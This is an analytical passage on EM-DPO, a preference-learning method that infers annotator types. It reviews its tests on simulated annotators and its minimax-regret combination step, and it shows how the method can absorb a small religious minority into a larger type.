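### Tests on simulated annotators

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on Mistral 7B with simulated annotators. The first test used GlobalOpinionQA questions and 1,500 annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each with 32 binary labels. The researchers drew every annotator's answers from their country's survey results and chose the rejected options at random. They set the number of types at four. For each country, the table shows the share of test pairs that the best of the type models ordered correctly:

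| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per country, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Simple clustering, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Pooled DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

The averages range from 73.0% for pooled DPO to 74.0% when the countries are known, so EM-DPO had little room to improve. It produced larger margins than every other method, including training on known countries. The researchers suggest that it found hidden structure within countries, but that seems unlikely because their simulated annotators had no lasting views beyond those of their country. The larger margins may only mean that EM-DPO's models had moved further from the reference model.

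This design also can't show that inferred types fit people better than recorded groups do, because the types of annotator differed only by country. The test questions were rewordings of the training questions, which makes the task easier than predicting opinions on new topics.

The second test compared choices between two and three answers. Three simulated personalities chose the phrases that suited them best. Personalities 1 and 2 had exactly opposite preferences, and each annotator supplied one label:

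| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three answers | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two answers | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Pooled DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Using three answers instead of two helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what the models achieved when the personalities were known. Identifiability may not explain the whole gain, because a choice among three answers contains more information than a choice between two. Personality 3 did better under pooled DPO than under either version of EM-DPO.

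### Combining the types' models

A developer who knows a user's type can give them that type's model. For users whose type is unknown, EM-DPO has a further stage that trains one model to limit the largest regret, which doesn't depend on arbitrary constants in the rewards. If $\hat r_k$ is the implicit reward of type $k$'s model $\pi_k$, the regret of a shared model $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}[\hat r_k(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r_k(y)]$$

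This is the average reward that type $k$ loses by getting the shared model instead of its own. Training alternates between DPO on weighted pairs and an update that increases the weight of types with high regret. The weight on an annotator's pairs is the average of the type weights, weighted by the annotator's probability of belonging to each type. For the annotator who is 79% likely to be type 1, it is 0.50 when both types count equally and falls to 0.33 when training raises type 2's share of the weight to 80%.

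On the opinion data, the largest regret was 1.73, which is 46% lower than the 3.18 for pooled DPO. An equal mixture of the type models had 3.54. On the personality data, the largest regret was 3.44, which is 17% lower than the 4.14 for pooled DPO, and the equal mixture had 6.26. Chidambaram and colleagues calculated these regrets for the inferred types. The personality data produced four types from three personalities, so a low regret for every type doesn't show that every real group did well.

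### What happens to a small protected group

Types can absorb a small group that agrees with a larger one on most questions. Suppose 45 of 1,500 annotators belong to a religious minority, and each annotator labels 32 questions. The minority's members answer 30 of the questions like type 1, and each of those answers is 1.4 times as likely under type 1 as under type 2. The other two questions concern religious dress, and the members' answer to each is four times as likely under type 2 as under type 1. If the two types are equally common, the odds that a member belongs to type 1 are still about 1,500 to 1.

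If type 1 has 750 members, the minority of 45 is 6% of it. If everyone else in the type prefers the opposite answer about religious dress, then with β at 0.1 and equal reference odds, the type's model would favour that answer by about 900 billion to 1. The regret step wouldn't help, because it compares the shared model with the type's own model, which already excludes the minority's preference. Adding types might separate the group, but a method that optimises overall fit probably wouldn't form a type for 45 people, since doing so would improve the fit very little.

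Someone who belongs to a recorded group can point to its results and ask for better ones. An inferred type has no name, its members don't know that they share it, and it has no organisation to speak for it or accept a compromise. Its boundaries can also move when the developer changes $K$ or the starting point. A value profile would make a type easier to describe, but shared tastes don't establish a claim to protection, since people who prefer short answers could form a type as easily as a persecuted minority could.

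Inferred types are the more promising basis for personalisation, since a person's own labels predict their judgments much better than demographics do. Developers still need recorded groups to check the results. They could infer types during training, then measure how well the model serves each recorded group, including on the few topics where its members differ from everyone else. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest combining the two more closely, by starting EM from annotators' demographics and then using the labels to revise the types. That might give a small group its own type at first, but later rounds could still merge it into a larger one.

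A developer could prevent this by adding recorded groups to the regret step alongside the inferred types. Each added group would need its own model for comparison. The 45 members of the religious minority supply only 1,440 pairs, of which 90 concern religious dress, so the estimate of their regret would be least reliable on the questions that matter most to them.
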